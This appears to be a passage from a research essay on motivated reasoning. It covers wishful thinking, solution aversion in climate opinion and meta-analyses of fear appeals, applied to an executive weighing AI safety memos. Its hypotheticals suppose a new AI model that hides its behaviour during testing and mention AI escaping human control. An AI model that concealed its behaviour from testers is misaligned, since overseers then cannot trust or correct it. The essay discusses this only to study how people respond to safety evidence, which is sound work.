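Earlier studies often failed to find wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues list an unpublished experiment by Mayraz that found it, a later replication attempt that found pessimism instead, a study by Coutts that found it in one of three tasks, and one by Barron that didn't find it. Krizan and Windschitl pooled earlier studies in 2007 and found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but did not find that people state higher probabilities for those outcomes. Nearly all the earlier economic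 experiments involved possible gains, so Engelmann and colleagues ran a fifth experiment with 600 people to compare gains with losses. Everyone faced the same range of final payments, but half saw the outcomes as losses and half as gains. Wishful thinking shifted answers by about 14 points for losses, while answers for gains shifted about 5 points in the opposite direction. This supports the idea that wishful thinking is mainly a response to threats, although more independent replications would help.

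The bias is also modest. In the shock experiment, people on average put the chance they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. Larger losses made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias. Individuals varied a lot, and some consistently expected the worst. Engelmann and colleagues caution that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting, so these figures can't be used to predict how much an executive would underestimate a 20% risk.

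The main limitation of these experiments is that no participant could prevent the shock or the loss. They show that people bend bad news when nothing can be done, but not whether people would bend it less if they had a fix. Engelmann and colleagues propose an experiment to test this, in which some participants could take a costly action to avert the bad outcome.

### Workers who had to go back

The pandemic created a similar situation outside the laboratory. In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) used a survey they carried out in May 2020 to study American workers whose employers had set a date for them to return to the workplace and who had no choice about returning. The sample had more than 3,800 people, according to Karoub (2022), in *Workers returning to the office soon become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*.

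Workers who were due back soon were more optimistic than those due back later about their chances of catching the virus at work and about how ill it would make them. Some of this could be a reasonable response to news about masks or screens at their workplace. But the workers due back soon were also more pessimistic about the risk of staying at home, and safety measures at work can't explain that. Both beliefs would have made going back feel like less of a sacrifice.

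The shift was larger among people over 60 or with health conditions that made the virus more dangerous to them. This suggests dread rather than inattention, because inattention should have faded as the stakes rose. Engelmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger losses did not produce significantly more bias. The results may differ because losing £5 is hardly comparable to becoming seriously ill.

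Orhun and colleagues did not compare these workers with others who could choose to stay at home, so their study doesn't show what a fix would do either. People also play down risks they could easily avoid. In *Motivated Risk Assessments*, Islam gave 434 people café vouchers worth either €10 or €1.50 during the pandemic. Those with the larger voucher went to cafés more often and rated the risk as lower, and they lowered their rating before they went. They could have avoided the danger by staying at home, but they would have missed the treat. *Belief in numbers* (2013) describes women who disbelieved estimates of their own breast cancer risk in an online programme about drugs that can reduce it. A fix may make people more willing to look at a risk without making them judge it accurately.

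### When not knowing is reasonable

Someone may have good reasons to decline a Huntington's test. The result can't lead to a cure, she can't forget it once she knows, and she may value several years of hope more than the chance to plan better. Oster and colleagues model her choice as the best one for her, and warn against revealing genetic results to people who haven't asked for them.

Choosing not to know can still have drawbacks. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Do patients want all the info available from their doctors*, the economist Russell Golman points out that people who know their result can make better decisions about money and children. He adds that people often recover from bad news when they didn't expect to. If so, they overestimate how much misery they avoid by not knowing. False optimism about something unavoidable can also do damage when people still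 control the timing. In *Motivated Procrastination*, participants had four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length, and those with more room to fool themselves expected it to be easier and put off more of the work.

The defence depends on the same person getting both the comfort and the consequences. It is weaker for a woman at risk of Huntington's who is deciding whether to have children, because a child could inherit the gene. It is much weaker for an executive who declines to test whether her company's new model hides its behaviour. She avoids the dread, but an accident would mostly harm other people, who had no say in her decision. Oster and colleagues make a similar exception for contagious diseases, where more testing may be better for society even if each person would prefer not to know.

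She may also be wrong that nothing can be done. Even if she has no remedy herself, a regulator could delay the model's release, customers could keep it away from critical systems, and outside researchers could start looking for a remedy. But none of them will learn about the problem from her if she never runs the test. Engelmann and colleagues report that participants in Islam's café study played down the risk to other people rather than to themselves, which is another reason for concern.

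NPR (2014) reported that making tests routine might reduce avoidance, because the tests would attract less attention and cause less anxiety, but cautioned that the idea needs more study. An AI company could run the same safety tests on every new model before release, whatever the executive expects them to find. She would have fewer chances to avoid the results, although she could still explain them away.

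## Do people deny a problem when they dislike the proposed fix?

Solution aversion could make the executive doubt the memo proposing a costly rule, even if the danger doesn't frighten her. Researchers have tested for this reaction mostly in American adults and on the topic of climate change. Their experiments suggest that a proposed remedy can change how people judge the evidence for a problem. But the most striking result comes from a small experiment, and part of the effect may be that people are reasonably cautious about whoever proposes the remedy.

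### Carbon taxes, green technology and gun laws

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) asked why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They suspected that Republicans were reacting to the remedy they heard about most, government regulation. Some researchers had instead attributed the gap to a difference in how much the two groups fear climate change itself. Campbell and Kay ran four studies, three of which were experiments with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*.

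Testing whether people deny a problem because they dislike the fix takes experiments, since a correlation can't show which attitude causes the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, report that most Republicans in their 2014 and 2016 surveys believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. The more firmly people believed in it, the more they supported a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, and this link was stronger among Republicans. But as Van Boven and colleagues point out, people might oppose the policy because they doubt climate change, or doubt climate change because they oppose the policy.

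In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. They then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming, which emphasised either a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, or the free market, with innovative green technology as an example. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats gave similar answers either way.

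A gap of 33 percentage points is very large for such a small change in the text, since messages about climate change usually shift beliefs only slightly. The estimate is also very imprecise. If 30 Republicans read each version, roughly what an evenly divided sample of 120 would allow, the gap amounts to about ten people, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 56 points. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

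The percentages also don't show how many Republicans would have accepted the forecast if no remedy had come with it. The tax may have lowered belief, the free-market policy may have raised it, or both. So we can't tell from them whether proposing a costly rule would make the executive less likely to acknowledge a risk, or whether proposing an easy measure would make the executive more likely to.

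People might also reasonably give a low answer because they expect the policy to work and therefore expect less warming. But this would explain the result only if Republicans thought regulation was more likely to succeed than green technology, which seems unlikely.

Democrats may have shown no reaction because neither remedy offended them. Campbell told VICE News that the free-market policy still dealt with a problem Democrats care about, and that most of them accept some free-market ideas. To find solution aversion on the left, he and Kay needed a remedy that liberals dislike, so after another experiment, on air pollution that harms the lungs, they ran one on violent home break-ins.

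In that experiment, some participants read a proposal to loosen gun laws and others read a proposal to tighten them. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposal was to loosen the laws. This makes it less likely that the climate result is peculiar to conservatives. However, Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) says that one version claimed gun control would reduce such violence and the other claimed it would increase it. Someone who thinks the second claim is false has a fair reason to trust the rest of that text less, whatever she wants to be true.

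### An experiment that included no remedy

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) used much larger samples, 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and included a group that read about no remedy. Geoengineering means deliberately changing the Earth's environment on a large scale to offset some of the harm from warming, for example with machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air or vessels that whiten clouds so they reflect more sunlight.

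The working paper *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes an experiment in which each participant first read one of three news stories. In the first, a scientific academy called for limits on carbon dioxide even stricter than a target the United Nations had approved. In the second, the same academy called for more investment in geoengineering as a better alternative to stricter limits. The third was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had assembled from real studies. It warned that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, and that the limits under discussion would not prevent a series of disasters. Participants rated how convincing the research was, whether its authors were biased, and whether policymakers should wait for more studies.

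The researchers also measured participants' values, because they expected the stories to affect people in opposite ways. "Hierarchical individualists" prize commerce and industry and tend to dismiss environmental risks that would justify restricting them. "Egalitarian communitarians" see commerce and industry as sources of unfairness and readily believe they are dangerous.

Hierarchical individualists gave the research more credit after the geoengineering story than after the story about stricter limits, by 0.17 standard deviations. Egalitarian communitarians, who lean liberal, gave it less credit, by 0.20. Both sides therefore reacted to the remedy, whereas Campbell and Kay had not found such a reaction among liberals for climate change. The shifts were small. If answers follow a bell curve, the gap between 22% and 55% in Campbell and Kay's experiment is about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly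 five times the shift among hierarchical individualists. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and materials, but the larger experiment is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

The traffic-light story mentions no remedy, so it provides the baseline that Campbell and Kay's percentages lack. The two groups disagreed about the research about as much after reading about geoengineering, the welcome remedy, as after reading about traffic lights, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win over sceptics with a welcome fix. In the American sample, they disagreed more after reading about stricter limits, the unwelcome remedy.

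People's views on climate change itself moved even less. The gap between the two groups on climate risk did not vary significantly with the story they had read. Average concern was slightly higher (0.13 standard deviations) after the geoengineering story than after the traffic-light story. Perhaps the fix made the danger easier to accept, or perhaps readers inferred that scientists must be worried if they are considering geoengineering. The risk scale also combined a general rating of the danger with a question about what would happen "unless steps are taken", so it doesn't separate beliefs about the overall risk from beliefs about the risk if nothing is done.

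The stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies. The story about stricter limits showed smokestacks and Indian women under a "Save the climate" banner, while the geoengineering story showed artists' impressions of new machines. Kahan and colleagues chose the pictures to strengthen each story's cultural associations. Readers who disliked the banner might have been less receptive even if both stories had proposed the same policy.

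Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015) objects that the invented geoengineering story did not reflect mainstream scientific opinion, or even the views of geoengineering advocates. This is a good reason to doubt that accurate information about geoengineering would have the same effect. It is less of a problem for the narrower finding that a remedy, real or not, can change how people judge a piece of research.

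The geoengineering story also may not have improved anyone's judgment. About half of the reduction in disagreement came from egalitarian communitarians becoming less convinced by research based on real science. Kahan and colleagues regard less polarised judgment as a success in itself, because they want people with different values to consider evidence together. The result is less encouraging if the goal is for more people to see a danger accurately. In an AI company, a fix that reassures sceptical executives might likewise make some worried engineers trust the evidence less, if they dislike the fix.

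### Later tests

*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* describes a British survey experiment that also compared a technical fix with no fix. It reports that a short introduction to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth had no effect on most people's trust in climate science, but raised trust among conservatives who had first answered a question about paying taxes on polluting energy. The paper describes this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike state regulation.

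This fits what Kahan and colleagues found. In both experiments, a technical fix made conservative-leaning people more receptive when the alternative they had in mind was a tax or a limit. Otherwise, it did little to change how they judged the science. If that is right, an acceptable fix works mainly by removing an objection that an unacceptable fix created. But the British result comes from one subgroup and one question order, and researchers who look at many subgroups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

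Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether free-market messages work. The host of a Niskanen Center podcast describes a study, co-authored by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University, which found that conservatives accept climate change more readily when a message highlights possible free-market solutions. But Zhou (2016) found that such messages can backfire. Republicans who read a paragraph linking climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disaster preparation became more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves, and surer of their views.

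These results don't quite contradict each other. Zhou's paragraphs tried to persuade Republicans to support action on climate change, and he measured that support. A Republican might accept a forecast more easily because it comes with a free-market remedy and still resent being told to do something about it. Still, his experiment shows that a communicator can't count on a free-market theme to soften resistance.

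Each of these experiments changed the materials, the questions or the country, so they test the general idea but don't show whether the 33-point gap would appear again. Caution is warranted because large projects that repeat published social science experiments have confirmed only about half of them, usually with smaller effects. Researchers have also applied the idea to new subjects faster than they have tested it there. In *Why Some People Resist Advice on How to Behave in the Pandemic* (2020), an opinion piece, Campbell used solution aversion to explain why people ignored health advice. This is plausible, but people who fully believed in the virus might also have ignored the advice because following it was tiresome.

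### What a remedy reveals about the speaker

Campbell told Duke Today that, logically, the proposed solution to a problem shouldn't influence whether someone believes in the problem. This is true if they can check the evidence. Usually they can't, so they have to decide how far to trust the person presenting it, and the proposed solution is a clue to that person's trustworthiness.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks a forecast is as likely to be true as false before she sees it. She believes a neutral scientist would be four times as likely to publish it if it were true as if it were false. An advocate who wants a new tax might publish it in either case, so she thinks he would be only one and a half times as likely to publish it if it were true. By Bayes' rule, which says how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief,

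odds after the forecast = odds before × how many times likelier the forecast is if true

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a forecast is true. If she takes its author for a neutral scientist, reading it raises her odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the remedy on the last page makes her take him for an advocate, her odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The remedy then leaves her belief 20 percentage points lower than it would have been, though she has no wish for the forecast to be false. If she is wrong about the author, she has misjudged whom to trust, which is different from denying the problem.

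*The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation (2019)*, a review, applies this criticism to the broader research on climate opinion. It concludes that the evidence is equally consistent with people trying to form accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which sources are credible. The difference matters because a reader who distrusts the author might change her mind if someone she trusts confirmed the forecast, while one who dislikes the tax would probably look for a new objection.

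Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested whether proposing a remedy affects trust in a scientist. They showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper opinion piece by a scientist called Dr Wilson about the flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers. Another added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand washing. A third added a controversial proposal, such as a law requiring everyone to get a flu shot every year. The table gives the change in his credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the version with no proposal.

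| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Only four of these changes are statistically significant: those for the controversial flu proposal, both severe weather proposals and the mild climate proposal. (A mistake in labelling the scale makes the exact figures a little less reliable.) So a controversial remedy reduced trust on one of the four topics, flu, and increased it on severe weather. The remedies affected trust partly by changing what people thought of Dr Wilson's motives, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

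Readers therefore do draw conclusions about a speaker from the remedy he offers, as the reasonable-inference explanation requires, but they don't always trust him less for a controversial proposal. The average for climate change may also combine opposite reactions, with some people trusting him more for the controversial proposal and others less. We can't tell from the experiment whether people's belief in the danger changed along with their trust in the scientist.

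On two topics, a scientist who offered a modest fix was more credible than one who offered none, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is mildly encouraging for the memo that proposes an easy measure. Readers may find someone who only lists dangers less helpful, or suspect that he is holding something back.

### Party loyalty and protest answers

Readers can also infer from a remedy which political side the evidence belongs to. Kahan and colleagues argue that one citizen's belief about climate change makes almost no difference to the harm she will suffer from it, but that disagreeing with her friends and colleagues about it can damage relationships she depends on. She therefore does better in daily life if she believes what her group believes. On this account, Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment may have doubted the forecast because the carbon tax made it sound like something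 Democrats say, even if they had no strong feelings about the tax.

Following one's party is also motivated reasoning, but it calls for a different response. If people dislike the tax itself, a cheaper remedy should help no matter who proposes it. If they are following their party, a cheaper remedy will do little while their own leaders reject the evidence, and a costly one may do little harm if their own leaders propose it. An experiment could attribute the same remedy to a Republican sponsor for some participants and a Democratic sponsor for others, then ask whether they believe the forecast.

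Some participants may not have changed their beliefs at all. Campbell and Kay asked people to evaluate a policy along with the forecast. A Republican who had just read about a carbon tax might have used the temperature question to protest the tax, much as someone might answer "no" to "Is crime a serious problem here?" because she suspects that "yes" will count as support for more police. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying people for accurate answers, but only if they can check the answers.

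### How to separate denial from caution

To rule out reasonable inference, researchers need a case where the message gives people no reason to change their minds. In an essay for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan proposes defining politically motivated reasoning by comparison with a simple Bayesian model. *The Fake News Effect (2020)* builds such a comparison into its experiment. A participant first answers a factual question with a number she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then receives a message that the true figure is higher or lower than her answer, from a source that may be either reliable or false. Since she considered both directions equally likely, the message gives her no evidence about whether the source is reliable. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her politics, her earlier beliefs can't explain the difference.

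The paper found this kind of bias on many topics, which is good evidence that politically motivated reasoning exists. But its messages contained no remedies, so it doesn't show that disliking a proposed fix causes the bias.

*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning (2020)* describes two further experiments that separate political motives from the wish for good news. One used questions on which the pleasant answer sometimes suited a person's politics and sometimes did not. The other used questions about good or bad news that had little connection to anyone's identity. As the title suggests, a pleasant answer alone is not enough to make people distort the evidence. This favours political loyalty over dread as an explanation for solution aversion. The electric-shock experiments, in which people misread threatening patterns, may differ because those participants faced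 a shock or a loss themselves.

Researchers could easily adapt these methods to remedies by showing everyone the same safety evidence and explaining that a lottery had decided which recommendation would appear beneath it. Readers could then learn nothing about the author from the recommendation, so if a disliked one still lowered their belief in the risk, mistrust of the author could not be the reason. Researchers could also include a group that received no recommendation, to see whether a welcome remedy raises belief or an unwelcome one lowers it.

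None of these experiments on remedies has done all of this. Kahan and colleagues came closest, because the academy that recommended the remedy had no connection with the scientists who did the climate research. A participant who distrusted the academy had no direct reason to think those scientists were biased. But she might still have suspected climate scientists in general, and the geoengineering story could have reassured her that they weren't all hostile to industry.

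### From voters to AI executives

All of this evidence comes from members of the public, and none of it concerns AI. None of the experiments compares a fix that AI leaders would like with no fix. Party loyalty may also matter less for AI risks on which the parties have not yet taken firm and opposite positions, because people can't tell as easily from a proposed rule which party the evidence is associated with. If party labels caused most of the effect in the climate experiments, the effect should be weaker for those risks.

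Other differences could make this tendency stronger. A voter loses little by believing a climate forecast, but the inspection law would delay the executive's own company by a year, and her admission that the danger is real could help the law pass. She may also have a professional identity to protect. Hierarchical individualists in Kahan and colleagues' study welcomed geoengineering as a triumph of human ingenuity and disliked limits on industry. People who have spent their careers building AI might similarly welcome a monitoring program and dislike a pause.

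She also has better reasons than most voters to ask who is offering the remedy. A safety team that has long wanted an inspection law may interpret ambiguous test results as support for it. A vendor selling a monitoring program has a motive to exaggerate the danger too, so even an easy fix could make her trust the evidence less. If her own engineers found the problem and someone else proposed the remedy, she would have less reason to be suspicious, and it would be easier to tell whether she was in denial.

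Kahan and colleagues note that the real world has no "control condition", because people hear about climate science while they are arguing about what to do. Executives likewise already know about proposals to license, inspect or slow down the most capable AI models. An executive who reads a memo with no remedy may therefore think of the one she likes least. If the climate results apply to her at all, she is more like the participants who had just read about a tax or a stricter limit than those who had read about traffic lights. In that case, offering an easier fix might make her somewhat more willing to believe the evidence.

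## Do frightening messages work better when they say what to do?

A safety team that wants an executive to take its memo seriously must decide how alarming to make it and whether to recommend an action. Health campaigners have faced the same choice for decades. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat, and they have tested hundreds of them, mostly about smoking, cancer, HIV and other health risks. On average, fear appeals are more persuasive when they also describe a remedy that works. But researchers usually measured attitudes, plans or behaviour. Far fewer measured whether people believed in the danger, and the results of those studies conflict.

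### How fear could turn into denial

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students lectures on tooth decay, some much more frightening than others. The most frightening lecture did the least to change how students looked after their teeth. Janis and Feshbach suspected that people defend themselves against a message that makes them too anxious. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they described: people let their attention wander, turn on the speaker and reject his arguments, or ward off the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat. Only playing down the threat is denial in the strict sense, because someone who forgets a lecture or resents the lecturer may still believe what he said.

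Ronald Rogers gave the remedy a larger role in protection motivation theory, which he proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. In this theory, people consider how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them, along with the response efficacy, self-efficacy and costs described earlier. They protect themselves when the threat looks serious and the action looks worthwhile. The theory explains why an executive might reject the inspection law in the costly-rule memo, but not why she would doubt the danger. She could accept her team's 20% estimate and still think the law isn't worth a year's delay.

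Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, does explain the doubt. As *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes it, a reader first judges the threat. If she thinks it is trivial or unlikely to affect her, she has no reason to read on. If she thinks it is serious, she becomes frightened and considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she acts against the danger. If she doubts either, she reduces her fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it. For example, a driver who is frightened by a film about texting at the wheel, but doubts he could stop, may decide that he can text safely.

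The table applies the model to an AI executive.

| | She trusts the fix and her ability to use it | She doubts the fix or her ability to use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger seems serious** | She acts. Convinced that the new model hides its behaviour, she has the monitoring program installed. | She defends herself against the fear. Told that nobody can correct the behaviour, she decides the tests were artificial. |
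| **The danger seems slight** | She does little. She thinks the model is too weak to cause an accident, so the monitoring program can wait. | She does little. She reads that there is no remedy and moves on, since she sees nothing that needs one. |

Denial occurs only in the top right cell, among people who first took the threat seriously. So if Witte is right, offering a fix should sway frightened executives much more than indifferent ones. An executive who has never thought that AI could escape human control would need better evidence of the danger, not a monitoring program. But frightened deniers and calm sceptics may say the same things in public.

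### What the pooled experiments found

Single experiments on fear appeals are often small and contradict each other, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) concluded that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones. Strong fear changed behaviour the most when combined with a convincing remedy, and produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject or resisting the message, when the remedy was weak. This is probably the best evidence from the meta-analyses that the no-fix memo would make an executive defensive, although an executive could avoid the subject without believing it is harmless.

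*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. It compared people who had received a frightening message with people who had received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved people towards the recommended attitude, plan or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that the remedy would work or that people could carry it out, and 0.21 when it didn't.

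These effects are modest. Suppose we randomly pair someone who read the frightening message with someone from the comparison group. If the message had no effect, the person who read it would be closer to the recommendation in 50 of 100 such pairs. That number would be about 56 with an effect of 0.21 and about 62 with an effect of 0.43.

Tannenbaum and colleagues did not separate statements that the recommended action works (response efficacy) from statements that people are able to do it (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, did so using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 with a response-efficacy statement and 0.18 without one. Self-efficacy statements made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). But only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis varied self-efficacy statements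 independently of response-efficacy statements.

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at experiments in which everyone received an equally frightening message and only the information about the remedy varied. The effect was much larger, at 0.79, though it came from just 19 comparisons with 2,166 people. Messages that said only that the remedy works did about as well as those that also said people could carry it out. If this applies to AI, a safety team should give its executive good evidence that the monitoring program catches the behaviour, and not only tell her how easily the engineers could install it.

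*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) is the strictest and smallest of the meta-analyses. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy, in every combination, and then measured what people did. Six studies qualified. More threatening messages changed behaviour only when people had a remedy they could trust and use (an effect of 0.31 standard deviations), and better remedies changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71 standard deviations).

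| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear with a good remedy | Effect of fear without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies, behaviour only | 0.31 | None detected |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons; intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

### Does fear backfire when there is no remedy?

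These researchers all agree that a good remedy makes a frightening message more effective, but they disagree about what happens without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that fear alone backfires, moving people away from the recommendation, from the weak hypothesis that it just helps less. Their results support the weak hypothesis, as they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. Peters and colleagues are much more cautious, and recommend threatening messages only when a pilot study has shown that the campaign makes people more confident in the remedy.

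The two analyses disagree partly because they counted different experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared one experiment with another, which they acknowledge gives only correlational evidence. Messages that mention a remedy may also differ in other ways, such as being better written. Peters and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring each experiment to vary both the threat and the remedy, but this left them with so few studies that one or two unusual results could change the answer.

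A second difficulty is that readers may already know a remedy that the message leaves out. Most adults know that they can avoid lung cancer by not smoking and injuries by wearing a seat belt. As Witte and Allen pointed out, people who hear nothing about efficacy fall back on their own experience and beliefs. The 0.21 and 0.18 in the table therefore come from studies that included many people who already knew what to do, and may be poor evidence about a danger for which no remedy exists.

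Experiments in which people were told the remedy was poor come closer to the no-fix memo. Smerecnik and Ruiter, for example, told some participants that condoms prevent HIV infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom. When Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the remedy, frightening people still had a small positive effect of 0.23. When the message said that the action was hard to do, the effect was 0.09 and could easily have been zero. Neither result shows fear backfiring. But there are few such experiments, probably because researchers consider it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves. Even these messages described a weak remedy rather than no remedy at all.

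The averages also combine very different results. In the HIV experiment, the threat raised people's intentions by 0.76 when the message praised condoms and lowered them by 0.19 when it cast doubt on them. In Smalec and Klingle's experiment, which encouraged people with bulimia to seek help, the threat had an effect of 1.40 when the message made seeking help sound easy and −0.60 when it made it sound hard. The two negative results could be due to chance, because the comparisons involved only 30 and 22 people. In Wong and Cappella's much larger study of smokers, the threat had an effect of 0.81 with a strong remedy and almost exactly zero with a weak one. In Wurtele and Maddux's study of women and exercise, the threat worked best when the message didn't mention efficacy.

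The dispute resumed in 2018, when Gerjo Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued that fear appeals usually fail to change health behaviour. According to James Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, they saw no convincing experiments in which fear worked on people who doubted that they could change, and smokers, the main audience for frightening warnings, tend to doubt that they can quit. Seven groups of researchers published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. One of the critics was Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote both large meta-analyses, so the dispute was partly between the people who had produced the conflicting figures.

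The two sides eventually agreed that fear has at best a small effect on people who don't think they can act, and that campaigners should help such people to act. They still disagreed about whether fear alone does harm. Some reviewers have since sided with the sceptics. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* concludes that fear appeals help only in rare circumstances. It cites an earlier review by Ruiter and colleagues, which found that messages designed to build confidence in the remedy protect people better than those designed to frighten them.

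### Acting on a danger and believing in it

It is tempting to conclude that a missing remedy makes people deny the threat, but a reader who never doubts the danger would behave in the same way. What she gains by acting depends on both the risk and the remedy:

gain from acting = *p* × *e* × *L* − *c*

As before, *p* is the conditional risk and *e* is the share of it that the remedy removes. Suppose the loss if the harm occurs, *L*, is 100 and the cost of the remedy, *c*, is 4. If the remedy halves the risk (*e* = 0.5), a reader who thinks the risk is 5% would expect a net loss of 1.5 from using it, so she does nothing. A message that convinces her the risk is 20% changes this to an expected net gain of 6, so she acts. If the remedy doesn't work at all (*e* = 0), she would lose 4 by using it whatever the risk, so the message doesn't change what she does.

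Peters and colleagues found this pattern. Threat mattered only with a good remedy, and the remedy mattered only with a serious threat. Witte's model predicts this, but common sense can explain it without any denial, since the reader in the example believes the 20% figure throughout. A true backfire would be harder to explain by common sense, because a useless remedy gives people no reason to do less after learning that the danger is greater. The large meta-analyses did not find a backfire. They are good evidence that remedies help people to act, but weak evidence that a missing remedy makes people deny the danger.

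There is less evidence about action than there appears to be, because many studies measure only attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that frightening messages generally improved both. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Researchers also often don't measure whether people felt afraid. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, 71 included such a measure.

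### Experiments that measured belief

Studies that measured belief in a threat have usually found that frightening messages raised it or left it unchanged. Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals made people rate the threat as more severe and themselves as more susceptible to it. More recently, *When information security depends on font size* tested computer security warnings on nearly 1,500 people. The warnings varied in how threatening they were and how much they stood out. People's fear and their intention to protect themselves differed significantly between warnings, but the differences in how vulnerable they felt fell just short of significance. People's intentions can evidently shift without much change in their estimate of the risk.

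These results don't show whether a remedy would have made people more likely to believe the messages. The experiment closest to the executive's three memos is in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), in which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, an article about global warming. Both versions began with the same scientific findings, but one ended with warnings of catastrophe and the other with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce carbon emissions. Students who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical about global warming. Those who read the dire ending became more sceptical if they strongly believed that the world is just and that people generally get what they deserve.

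Feinberg and Willer argue that a disaster that harms innocent people contradicts this belief in a just world, and that some people resolve the conflict by doubting the disaster. In a second experiment, with 45 people, they used a word puzzle to remind some participants of the idea of a just world, then showed everyone videos of children threatened by global warming. Those who had been reminded were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

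This is the clearest evidence that mentioning a fix can affect belief in a danger even when the evidence for the danger stays the same. It also suggests that people don't need to be able to carry out the fix themselves, since the hopeful article described what engineers might do. An executive might likewise find the no-fix memo easier to accept if it mentioned a promising research programme, even one outside her company. But the samples were very small. The dire ending also added descriptions of catastrophe, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from those and how much from the missing solutions. A third version that ended after the scientific findings would have helped to separate the two effects.

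By contrast, three later experiments in *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (Morris et al., 2020) found that pessimistic endings made people think climate change was a greater risk than optimistic ones did. The pessimistic endings stirred stronger emotions, which seemed to account for the difference.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Feinberg and Willer asked whether people doubted that global warming was real, while Morris and colleagues asked how great a risk it posed. A hopeful ending could make someone more willing to accept that the problem exists and, reasonably, less worried about how it will turn out. In the terms used for the executive, the person's conditional risk belief could rise while their overall risk belief falls. This is a guess, because neither set of experiments measured both beliefs. The mobile phone studies give it some support,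 because advice about precautions raised people's rating of the danger "without precautions" but had little effect on their general level of worry.

A far larger study suggests that any such effects on belief are small. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information and time spent on a tedious task that paid for real trees. Presenting gloomy facts about the effects of climate change increased willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Making climate change feel closer to participants' own lives raised belief the most, but only by about 2%. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

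The study doesn't settle whether adding a solution makes a gloomy message work better, because it didn't test a version with one. But it does show that a single measure can mislead. Gloom seemed to be the best approach when judged by sharing, but nothing seemed to work when judged by tree planting. An executive may similarly forward an alarming memo to all her colleagues and then not change anything.

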